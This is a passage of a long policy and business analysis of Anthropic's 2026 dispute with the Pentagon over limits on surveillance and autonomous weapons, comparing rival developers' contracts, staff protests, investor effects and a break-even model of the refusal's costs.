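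Anthropic disclosed both the dispute and the founders' control before the sale, so new shareholders could offer less for the shares if either worried them. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, had given the company's governance a score of 8.0 before the S-1 came out. It expected the filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, which left more room for a fall than a rise. Axios thought some investors might value the shares at a discount because of the company's public benefit status.

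If buyers did demand a discount, existing owners, including the founders, bore much of the refusal's expected cost. Buyers at $83 would lose only if the refusal cost more than they had assumed, and they would gain if it cost less. This protection is weaker for people who invest through index funds, because the funds' managers buy to match an index without judging whether the price properly reflects the dispute with the Pentagon. HeadTopics reports an estimate that such funds would buy about $19 billion of the shares.

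## What other developers gained and lost by accepting the Pentagon's terms

Several of Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms, and their experience gives some idea of what Anthropic turned down and whether refusing left it worse off. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified use. The public has seen only parts of the contracts.

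### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February and published some of the wording the next day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic had insisted on limits on surveillance and weapons but not on automated decisions. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the supply chain designation and asked officials to offer every developer the same terms.

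OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, mostly because of how it would deliver its models. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI would keep control of its "safety stack", which includes software that checks how people use the model, and would involve its own security-cleared staff. The company said it could therefore verify for itself that nobody crossed its limits.

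The California court found that Anthropic had no such means of checking, although thezvi had understood in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov's monitoring software could refuse requests. If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI could notice a breach much more easily than Anthropic could.

Contract documents released after a lawsuit support part of that description. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amendment of 27 February under which OpenAI embeds engineers with the military, including in combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

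Another document from the same lawsuit contained a request for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a Pentagon draft and that the department removed the wording when the company objected. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from the model as well as fewer restrictions in the contract.

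### Which limits bind the Pentagon

A contractual limit adds a restriction only if it forbids a use that the law and the Pentagon's own policies allow. The table applies this test to the wording OpenAI published.

| Subject | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI's terms provide | Does it add a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | Broad military use with two exclusions | "All lawful purposes" | No |
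| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No |
| High-stakes decisions | No separate limit | The model may not make decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No |
| Domestic policing | No separate limit | Only what existing law permits | No |
| Surveillance, 27 February | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law | Probably not |
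| Surveillance, 2 March | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Probably yes |

#### Weapons

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on what Pentagon policy requires. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and no law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)). If the Pentagon decided that a weapon needed no human control, the clause would no longer stop OpenAI's model from directing it. Anthropic's exclusion would have stayed in force unless the company agreed to change it.

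OpenAI says this cannot happen because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not fix the law at the date of signing. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that savings banks' promise to comply with "all applicable statutes" covered future laws too. Parties that want to exclude later changes in the law normally need an explicit clause, and OpenAI has not published one.

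The court cases mostly concern laws that became stricter, so they offer limited guidance here. The worry about OpenAI's contract is that Pentagon policy might become looser, and a looser policy would not prevent the department from keeping a stricter promise. The contract's wording is a better reason for doubt, because the clause on human control has no date. OpenAI's published terms cite the January 2023 version of the directive only in a sentence about testing weapons before use, which might at best hold the Pentagon to the 2023 testing standard.

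OpenAI relies more heavily on its cloud-only delivery. It says this would not permit fully autonomous weapons because they need a model on the device. A Google researcher quoted by Nolan agreed that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network, so cloud-only delivery is only a partial safeguard.

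#### Surveillance

The first version of the surveillance clause left out the practice that worried Amodei most, which was agencies buying Americans' data from commercial brokers and analysing it with AI. Legal experts told Nolan that this can amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*.

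On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This appears to forbid something the law allows, and it comes close to what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement. That assurance is not in the two sentences of contract wording OpenAI released.

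Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, finds two weaknesses in the amendment. The amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might make its prohibition depend on how the government reads those laws. It also bans only *intentional* surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to find foreign agents in purchased phone location data, most of it from Americans, the model might profile thousands of Americans, and the Pentagon could say the profiling was unintentional.

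#### Enforcement

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms is who interprets them. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that did not depend on other legal authorities, while OpenAI accepted prohibitions defined by legal authorities that the Pentagon applies, so the department would usually decide first whether a use was allowed.

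Neither OpenAI's contract terms nor Anthropic's give the developer much help during an operation. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the misuse would already have happened. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract outside the usual procurement rules. Under such an agreement, a company has only the remedies it negotiated. Anthropic had the same type of agreement, so its clearer wording would have been no easier to enforce.

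The safety stack could block a forbidden request before the model carries it out, which makes it more useful than a right to sue. But the published terms do not specify what happens if it blocks a lawful request. Tillipman reports that Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to put up with the safety stack even when it was annoying. The Pentagon had also thought highly of Claude, but it still would not accept Anthropic's restrictions.

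### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information, as quoted in *Anthropic vs Pentagon* (2026), reported a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

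Google also gave up the kind of technical control that OpenAI relies on. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google must remove safeguards in its models if they prevent a lawful use the government wants. He saw no such duty in the public parts of OpenAI's contract, though OpenAI had published less of its contract. Google nevertheless says it has the same red lines as OpenAI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

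In February of that year, Google quietly left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report described by The Next Web. The Pentagon still signed with Google two months later. Officials seem to have objected much less to a company staying out of one weapons project than to a company restricting how they could use a general-purpose model.

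Elon Musk's xAI reached its agreement a few days before OpenAI. Nolan reports that it accepted "all lawful use", and the company has not published any limits. Altman told his staff he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model to the public. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states the common standard as "lawful operational use" but does not include prices or contract wording. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight had the same terms, and whether any had received wording that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic.

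The documents The Intercept obtained do not settle the point she raised. Those released for Google and xAI contain no section on system oversight, but The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on their classified work. OpenAI may have negotiated more protection than Google and xAI did, or the government may not yet have released their comparable pages.

### What the agreements were worth

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's (CDAO, 2025). Google's classified work came through an amendment to its existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). No company that accepted the new terms has published a higher ceiling. If OpenAI received the full $200 million over two years, it would earn $100 million a year, or about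 0.4% of its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

Actual spending may be far lower. HigherGov's record for OpenAI, last updated on 31 March 2026, shows the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million, 1% of the announced value. OpenAI also has a one-year agreement with US Cyber Command worth up to $3.5 million. These records may be incomplete because, as Poulson notes, agreements of this type are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. Nobody outside the companies and the Pentagon knows what Google, xAI or the other suppliers have earned from classified AI work.

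OpenAI's civilian business with the government grew too. In September 2026 the General Services Administration announced a 27-month agreement that lets federal, state and local agencies use ChatGPT models at half price, with no minimum spending (GSA). OpenAI is also waiving a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). For a million users, the waived fee would be $180 million a year, more than OpenAI could earn annually from its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI is giving up income now to win government users, which may pay off later if agencies come to depend on ChatGPT.

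The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms share its business, so none of them has the lead that Anthropic once had on the classified networks. A developer that accepts the terms can compete for work, but can also lose it to a better or cheaper model.

### Protest at OpenAI and Google

Employees objected before OpenAI had finished negotiating. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to an early count in Townhall. At least one senior employee resigned from OpenAI over the agreement, and consumers were deleting ChatGPT at the same time.

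OpenAI changed its terms within days. Altman approached Under Secretary Emil Michael about the surveillance wording, and the two sides agreed on new language but had not formally signed it by 3 March, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tillipman attributes the amendment to the public backlash, including the letter and the consumer boycott. These pressures came at the same time, so there is no way to tell how much the employees influenced the change. The protesters did not get a stronger clause on weapons.

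More than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The company confirmed the agreement a day later. By 4 May about 1,000 people had signed, far fewer than the thousands who had protested against Project Maven in 2018. Google did not change the contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called it "shameful".

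Protest was harder to organise than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from the venture capital firm SignalFire found that technology hiring had stalled at 75% of its pre-pandemic level. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

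Google may also have benefited from signing later than OpenAI. OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic was excluded, when the dispute was at its most visible, and faced a boycott and questions about its motives. By late April, Google could say that its competitors had already accepted similar terms.

### Recruiting and keeping researchers

If refusing the Pentagon's terms helped Anthropic hire even a few leading researchers, the benefit could exceed the value of the lost contract, especially since such researchers attract others (Fortune, 2026). A rival that accepted the terms could lose the same researchers.

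The evidence that this happened is anecdotal. In an analysis reposted as The Pixel Pioneers' *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026), the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer described a surge of interest in working at Anthropic. It offered the impression that the company's "seemingly principled stance" had perhaps given it a "halo effect". Anthropic's hiring of the prominent researcher Andrej Karpathy in May could have attracted applicants by itself, as could its rising valuation, since AI developers pay staff partly in shares.

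Most of the available figures describe the period before the dispute.

| Measure | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new staff still there after two years | Hired 2021 to early 2023 | 80% | 67% | 78% |
| Research and engineering hires per departure | 2025 | 22 | 5.7 | – |
| Research and engineering hires per departure | Third quarter of 2026 | – | – | About 2 |

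The retention figures come from SignalFire, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* specifies which hires they cover. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune (2025)). Anthropic was attracting engineers from both rivals well before it refused the Pentagon, so the refusal cannot explain this advantage, though its reputation for caution may have helped.

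The hires-per-departure figures come from a firm called Zeki and partly measure growth. Suppose two companies each lose 5% of their staff a year. One has 1,000 employees and hires 1,100 more, so it makes 22 hires for every departure. The other has 5,000 employees and hires 500, so it makes two. The first company looks far better at keeping people, although employees of both are equally likely to leave.

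DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, but many new AI companies were recruiting during those three years, and Google signed its classified agreement only near the end. The effect of Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions on recruitment is unknown without quarterly figures for both companies from before and after February 2026. SignalFire could measure it by recalculating how many engineers moved between the two companies in the months after the dispute.

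### Whether accepting was the better bargain

On one reading of this evidence, accepting brought modest revenue and official goodwill and did little lasting harm. This reading fits Google best, since it kept its contract, faced a smaller protest than in 2018 and made no concessions. OpenAI had a worse start, with a boycott, at least one resignation and a public apology from Altman, but it kept the Pentagon's business and expanded its work with civilian agencies.

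The goodwill is harder to value. By the end of September Trump was praising Amodei too, so Anthropic had not permanently lost the administration's favour outside the Pentagon by refusing. OpenAI and Google gained more from avoiding the penalties the government imposed on Anthropic, which made accepting worth much more. Krishna Rao's estimate of what Anthropic could lose from Pentagon work alone was at least as large as the ceiling on any of the original agreements.

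Rivals may instead have negotiated much of what Anthropic wanted without a confrontation. OpenAI's surveillance amendment is good evidence for this, since it covers purchased data and the Pentagon accepted it only days after breaking with Anthropic. But OpenAI may have got the amendment because of Anthropic's confrontation with the Pentagon. It had just lost one leading supplier, and Axios reported that the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI was also in doubt unless the two sides addressed surveillance. Employees and consumers were pressing OpenAI largely because Anthropic had made the issue public.

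OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer, but according to Bullock, Google's contract, signed eight weeks after the amendment, has no comparable guarantee against surveillance. No company is known to have obtained a limit on weapons as firm as the one Anthropic wanted.

Contract limits based on current law also change when the law or its interpretation changes. The Pentagon cannot change a statute without Congress, but it can revise its own directive, and Trump ordered such a revision in June. OpenAI's weapons clause could then permit more than it did when the company signed, without anyone amending the contract. Government lawyers can also reinterpret a surveillance law without telling the supplier.

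The law can also become stricter. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that emphasise human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If Congress enacted a firm requirement for human control, OpenAI's clause would incorporate it automatically. The Pentagon would also have to follow it when using models from Google or xAI, whatever their contracts said.

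## Whether a refusal can be sustained

A single calculation can combine the effects of a refusal on contracts, customers, staff and investors. It shows which inputs matter most and how much money a refusal must bring in to cover its costs. It does not estimate what the refusal cost Anthropic, because nobody outside the company knows all the inputs.

### The calculation

The yearly gain from refusing is:

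*gain = B − mC − m(p × s × R)*

B is the extra profit the refusal brings from customers, staff and investors. C is the yearly revenue from the lost contract, and R is the company's total yearly revenue. The government imposes a wider penalty with probability p, and the penalty removes a share s of total revenue. The profit margin m converts lost revenue into lost profit.

Suppose a refusal loses a company a contract worth $100 million a year, the most Anthropic could have averaged from its Pentagon agreement. The company has annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter figure, and faces a 10% chance each year of a penalty that removes 10% of that revenue. The expected loss from the penalty is 10% × 10% × $68 billion, or $680 million a year. Adding the lost contract brings the total to $780 million, 87% of it from the penalty.

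The lost profit is smaller than the lost sales, because Anthropic no longer has to pay to serve the customers who leave. Thezvi gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%, which would make the lost profit about $86 million. That is probably too low, because research costs and most of Anthropic's computing agreements continue when a customer leaves. If each lost dollar of sales saves only 40 cents of costs, the lost profit is $468 million. But the loss may be close to zero while other customers are waiting for computing power.

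If new customers are as profitable as the ones who left, the refusal breaks even at any profit margin once it brings in $780 million of extra sales a year. That is 1.1% of revenue, or 3.25 million people paying $20 a month for a full year. The table shows the results under different assumptions, with amounts in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | Chance of penalty | Share of revenue removed | Contract lost | Expected loss from penalty | Extra sales needed to break even |
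|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 10% | 100 | 680 | 780 (1.1% of revenue) |
| Penalty very unlikely | 1% | 10% | 100 | 68 | 168 (0.2%) |
| Penalty certain but limited to defence work | 100% | 0.5% | 100 | 340 | 440 (0.6%) |
| Lasting secondary boycott | 10% | 50% | 100 | 3,400 | 3,500 (5.1%) |
| Contract ten times as large | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 680 | 1,680 (2.5%) |

The penalty outweighs the $100 million contract if its probability multiplied by the share of revenue it would remove exceeds about 0.15%, the equivalent of a 1.5% chance of losing a tenth of revenue. The contract matters more only if a wider penalty is very unlikely or military spending on AI grows a great deal.

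Anthropic's position in December 2026 is closest to the case of a certain but limited penalty. The Section 4713 designation is already in force, and $340 million is within the range that finance chief Krishna Rao gave for Pentagon work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Al Jazeera and Reuters, reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions. Losses that large would be closer to the boycott case, but Anthropic's S-1 describes material losses only as possible.

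Much of the benefit of refusing could come from retaining staff. Thezvi puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300. Suppose that each year the refusal persuades 2% of staff to stay when they would otherwise have left, and that each departure would have cost $2 million in recruitment and delayed work. The company would save $212 million, nearly half of the $468 million in lost profit. No published data support either assumption, but the calculation shows that even a small effect on retention in a small workforce could matter.

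Investors are harder to include in B. A higher share price mostly reflects the customers and staff that investors expect the company to keep, so adding it would count the same benefit twice. The only investor benefit that belongs in B is the saving from raising money more cheaply.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. In the starting case, the company will probably lose $100 million of sales, but it has a one-in-ten chance of losing $6.9 billion. If that risk recurs independently every year, the chance of at least one such loss in five years is 41%. With more than $100 billion in cash, Anthropic could survive a year like that. It might not survive a boycott that cut off its chip supply, and it would then get none of the benefits expected in later years.

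### A small developer with half its sales in defence

Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year, half of it from one Pentagon contract. Refusing costs it $100 million for certain. A 10% chance of losing another 10% of revenue adds only $2 million to the expected loss, 98% of which comes from the contract. The developer would have to double its civilian sales to replace the contract revenue.

The penalty matters more if the developer sells to the military mainly through other companies. Suppose it sells $20 million directly to the Pentagon and $80 million to defence contractors for Pentagon work. The refusal alone would cost it $20 million, but a designation like Anthropic's would remove the $80 million too. If the chance of designation is 10%, the expected loss is $28 million, or 14% of revenue.

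In both versions the developer must keep paying its staff while it waits for a court ruling, and a company that had lost half its income might close before winning its case. Fear of losing the sale is therefore enough to discourage small defence suppliers from refusing, so the Pentagon hardly needs special penalties for them.

### Substitutes and bargaining power

A buyer's willingness to accept a restriction depends on how much worse its next choice is. Suppose the Pentagon values Claude without restrictions at $500 million a year and the best unrestricted alternative at $400 million. It should accept restrictions that cost it up to $100 million a year in lost uses. If the alternative improves to $480 million, that limit falls to $20 million.

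The cost of switching protects whichever supplier a customer is already using, so it favored Anthropic in February and favors its rivals now. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to a department post quoted by Fortune, and promised that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". A Pentagon witness told members of Congress that other vendors had come forward without the same contractual limits, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal.

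The Pentagon may become less dependent on any one supplier. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The government would still need leading models from developers, but owning the computers would make it easier to run several companies' models side by side. The request is 460 times the yearly value of Anthropic's agreement, which suggests that the contracts a developer gives up by refusing could grow quickly.

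Anthropic has more bargaining power where it has no close rival, as with its Mythos model, which Under Secretary Emil Michael treats as a separate matter. Civilian agencies were also slow to end their contracts. At a hearing on 30 July, Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan said that most agencies were still working with the company, that two had paused contracts, and that he knew of none that had cancelled since the March injunction (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Mongan admitted that his information was limited, and the government's lawyer said some agencies were only finishing trials due to end in August.

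When the government cannot replace a model, an exception is more likely, but the government also has more reason to compel the developer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic when Claude was the only leading model on classified networks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization among the political risks facing the company. The courts have not yet decided how far such compulsion could go.

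The Pentagon also has less leverage over Anthropic now that it has carried out its threat. In February, Anthropic could have avoided every loss by conceding. By December, the Pentagon had replaced Claude, and conceding would not bring back the old contract. A concession might end the designation and recover some sales to contractors, but Anthropic would lose whatever trust its refusal had earned. Officials could regain leverage by threatening something new or offering more than the old contract.

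### What other companies learn from the penalty

Both sides seem to have been thinking about other developers. According to Axios, Pentagon officials believed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written his 26 February statement partly for engineers at rival companies, and feared it would sour those companies' dealings with the department. They thought he should have refused more quietly. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic. In the first week of March, Northeastern Global News' *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say* (2026) suggested that the government might be using the designation as leverage in negotiations.

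At the July hearing, Lin asked about a government that ends a contract as a warning to others. James Harlow of the Justice Department answered that the lenient free speech test for a government acting as a customer would still apply if the warning was aimed at other contractors. He accepted that telling others not to do business with the company would look more like regulation. Mongan called the implications "staggering", because officials could then punish any contractor that criticised them and ask the courts for leniency.

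A rival now knows that the government will carry out such a threat, which could raise its estimate of the chance of a penalty (p). It also knows that a court stopped the boycott, which could lower its estimate of the share of revenue it would lose (s). Suppose it used to see a 1% chance of losing half its revenue and now sees a 50% chance of losing 1%. The expected loss is 0.5% of revenue in both cases, but the company no longer has to fear ruin, so a large developer might find refusing less frightening. The 1% loss would not apply to a small defence supplier, because even a penalty limited to defence could take half its sales.

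TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) predicts that technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. Companies could then leave the market or accept whatever terms the government sets. The associations had reason to stress departures, which would worry the government more, but the public record mostly shows acceptance. Eight companies had signed classified agreements by May, and no other large developer has publicly refused on Anthropic's terms. However, some of the eight may simply have wanted the business, and the public record doesn't show companies that quietly decide not to bid.

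### Why an expensive refusal tells customers more

Customers learn little from a developer's promises about safety, because a developer that expects never to be tested can promise as much as one that means it. Economists call an action a costly signal if insincere actors would lose so much by taking it that mostly sincere ones do.

Suppose customers think a developer is equally likely to believe in its limits or to have adopted them for show. If the limits cost almost nothing to keep, a sincere developer might keep them 90% of the time and an insincere one 85%. Seeing the developer keep them should then raise customers' confidence in its sincerity only from 50% to 51%. If keeping the limits would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a sincere developer might still keep them 90% of the time but an insincere one only 20%, so customers' confidence should rise to 82%.

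Anthropic's refusal meets the main condition because the company knew the danger beforehand. Hegseth had threatened it with a designation two days before Amodei published his statement. Afterwards, Anthropic announced that no punishment would change its position, which made a later retreat more embarrassing and so more damaging. Mongan reasoned similarly in court, arguing that a real saboteur would promise anything and then do the damage, rather than take a public stand over usage restrictions.

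Customers can still infer too much from the refusal. Anthropic showed that it would lose money rather than drop two particular limits, but a bank deciding whether to trust it with confidential records cares about different promises. Pentagon officials already thought Amodei was showing off to engineers, so they could see the refusal as a way to recruit engineers. A military buyer that sees how firmly Anthropic holds to its terms has a good reason to choose another supplier.

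A company that refuses quietly avoids much of the political danger but earns less trust, because customers cannot credit it for a refusal they never hear about. How publicly a company refuses therefore affects both B and p.

### How a refusal can end

#### Looser terms

Anthropic could end the dispute by relaxing its two remaining limits for the Pentagon, as it did with most of the others during the negotiations. There is no public sign that it has dropped either.

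Outsiders might not notice if a developer abandoned its refusal, because "other transaction" agreements like Anthropic's don't have to appear on the government's main spending website. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a proposal to make such agreements subject to the same public reporting as other contracts. Such reporting would reveal a new agreement, but not necessarily its usage terms. Google changed its principles openly in 2025, but a developer whose limits appear only in a contract could change them without announcing it.

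#### A settlement

No settlement was in sight at the end of November 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played the dispute down in September, but Michael restated the designation on X a day later, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The government was still opposing a rehearing in November.

The Pentagon has less reason to compromise than in March, when Michael thought the two sides were very close. It has won in the appeals court and has other models. Anthropic would gain more from lifting the designation than from a new contract, so it might accept a deal that brought no sales. A rehearing would improve Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon would then risk losing a precedent it could use against other suppliers.

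The two sides might also settle in practice without signing anything. The Pentagon could keep using Mythos under exceptions, buy the other models it needs from other developers, and leave the argument about weapons unresolved.

#### A change of government

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, they can hold hearings and demand documents, and their plans include examining federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools.

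Only the Pentagon, a court or a new law can lift the designation, so the election alone does not. Trump could veto a law, and if every member votes, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even without a veto, a bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would need some Republican support.

Developers that refuse might find a few allies in Congress. In March NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* quoted Brian Mast, a senior House Republican, saying that he wanted Anthropic and every other American AI company "in our toolbox". But a House committee rejected Representative Sam Liccardo's amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that decline to supply high-risk technology, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

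Congress may also struggle to make the Pentagon obey. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that lawmakers cannot legally enforce their requirements on an unwilling executive and must rely on funding, investigations and impeachment. Funding is probably the most useful of these, since the Pentagon wants tens of billions of dollars for AI.

A new president could lift the designation after January 2029. Some of Anthropic's earlier contracts date from the Biden administration, so a future government might accept limits like those in them, or it might prefer to keep the freedom that "any lawful use" gives it. If the penalty is certain but limited, Anthropic would meanwhile lose about $440 million in sales a year, which it can easily afford.

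#### Legislation on weapons and surveillance

If Congress banned the two disputed uses, Anthropic could accept an "any lawful use" clause without giving anything up. The ban would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, so rivals could not win business by permitting what Anthropic forbids.

The closest legislation is the annual defence bill for the 2027 financial year. According to Liang, the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how a weapon chose its targets, keep a database of failures and near misses, and test systems under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The bill would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

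These rules would address much of Anthropic's concern about unreliable models, but the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon could still select and attack a target by itself if an operator was able to intervene. The office that would do the testing also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The surveillance provisions are weaker, and Liang finds them less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, so they would do less to settle the dispute over data on Americans.

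The bill had not become law by the start of December. War on the Rocks reports that the House narrowly passed its version in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran. In November Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to "get resolved at the same time" as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers still trying to attach rules on chip exports. If Congress does not finish before the new members take their seats in January, the bill lapses and the new Congress must start again, probably with more support for limits on surveillance.

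Lawmakers are also wary of suppliers with too much control. Tech Policy Press describes part of an earlier defence act as a response to companies that hoped to own a missile defence system and license it to the Pentagon, raising fears that they could switch it off. If Congress restricted surveillance, it might also restrict suppliers' power to withhold their products.

#### Common limits across the industry

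If every leading developer insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have no substitute supplier, and each developer would lose less by refusing. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on the terms they will offer a customer or jointly refusing to serve one.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. In 1990 it ruled against Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, although they said better pay would protect poor defendants' rights. Developers could reply that both cases concerned prices and theirs does not. They would be testing that argument against a government that enforces antitrust law and is also the customer they refused.

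Companies can lawfully do some of this without an agreement among themselves. Each can adopt the same limits independently, and they can lobby together. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Nvidia and Amazon, wrote to the Pentagon in March to object to the designation. The government could also set common terms, as OpenAI asked. No joint limit on military use was public by December 2026. Thezvi reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company will not slow AI development on its own, because slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Anthropic did act alone on military limits, and its rivals took the work.

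### Private limits on an elected government

The most serious objection to a refusal is about authority more than money. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Judge Gregory Katsas made a similar point for the appeals court majority, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

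Amodei replied in his March statement for Anthropic that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, not operational decisions. That does not fully answer Thayer, because a ban on an area of use still rules out every mission within it, including some that commanders may lawfully order.

The word "veto" still overstates the power of limits that existed only in a contract. A conditional offer also leaves the government with more choices than the outright refusal that Thayer accepts. His argument is stronger once the military depends on a product, because a supplier could then use that dependence to impose new terms. But in this dispute the Pentagon, not the supplier, asked for new terms.

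Thayer's institute has also used Anthropic's warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a November brief from the institute pointed to the company's statements about the threats that advanced models pose to the world. If the technology is as dangerous as Anthropic thinks, a private board seems poorly placed to decide how an army may use it. That is a good argument for public rules, but a weaker one for "any lawful use" while the law barely addresses those dangers. It also gives the Pentagon no reason to prefer suppliers whose models carry the same risks but who do not mention them.

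The trade associations in TechNet's brief argue that the government has relied for decades on buying commercial products on commercial terms, and that turning a disagreement over those terms into a security finding puts this practice at risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) draws a similar principle from the California ruling, that either side may reject the other's terms but the government may not punish a refusal with powers from outside the deal. Winning an election does not by itself entitle a government to make a company produce whatever it wants. If elected officials need to compel a sale, they can use a law that Congress passed for that purpose and defend their decision in court.

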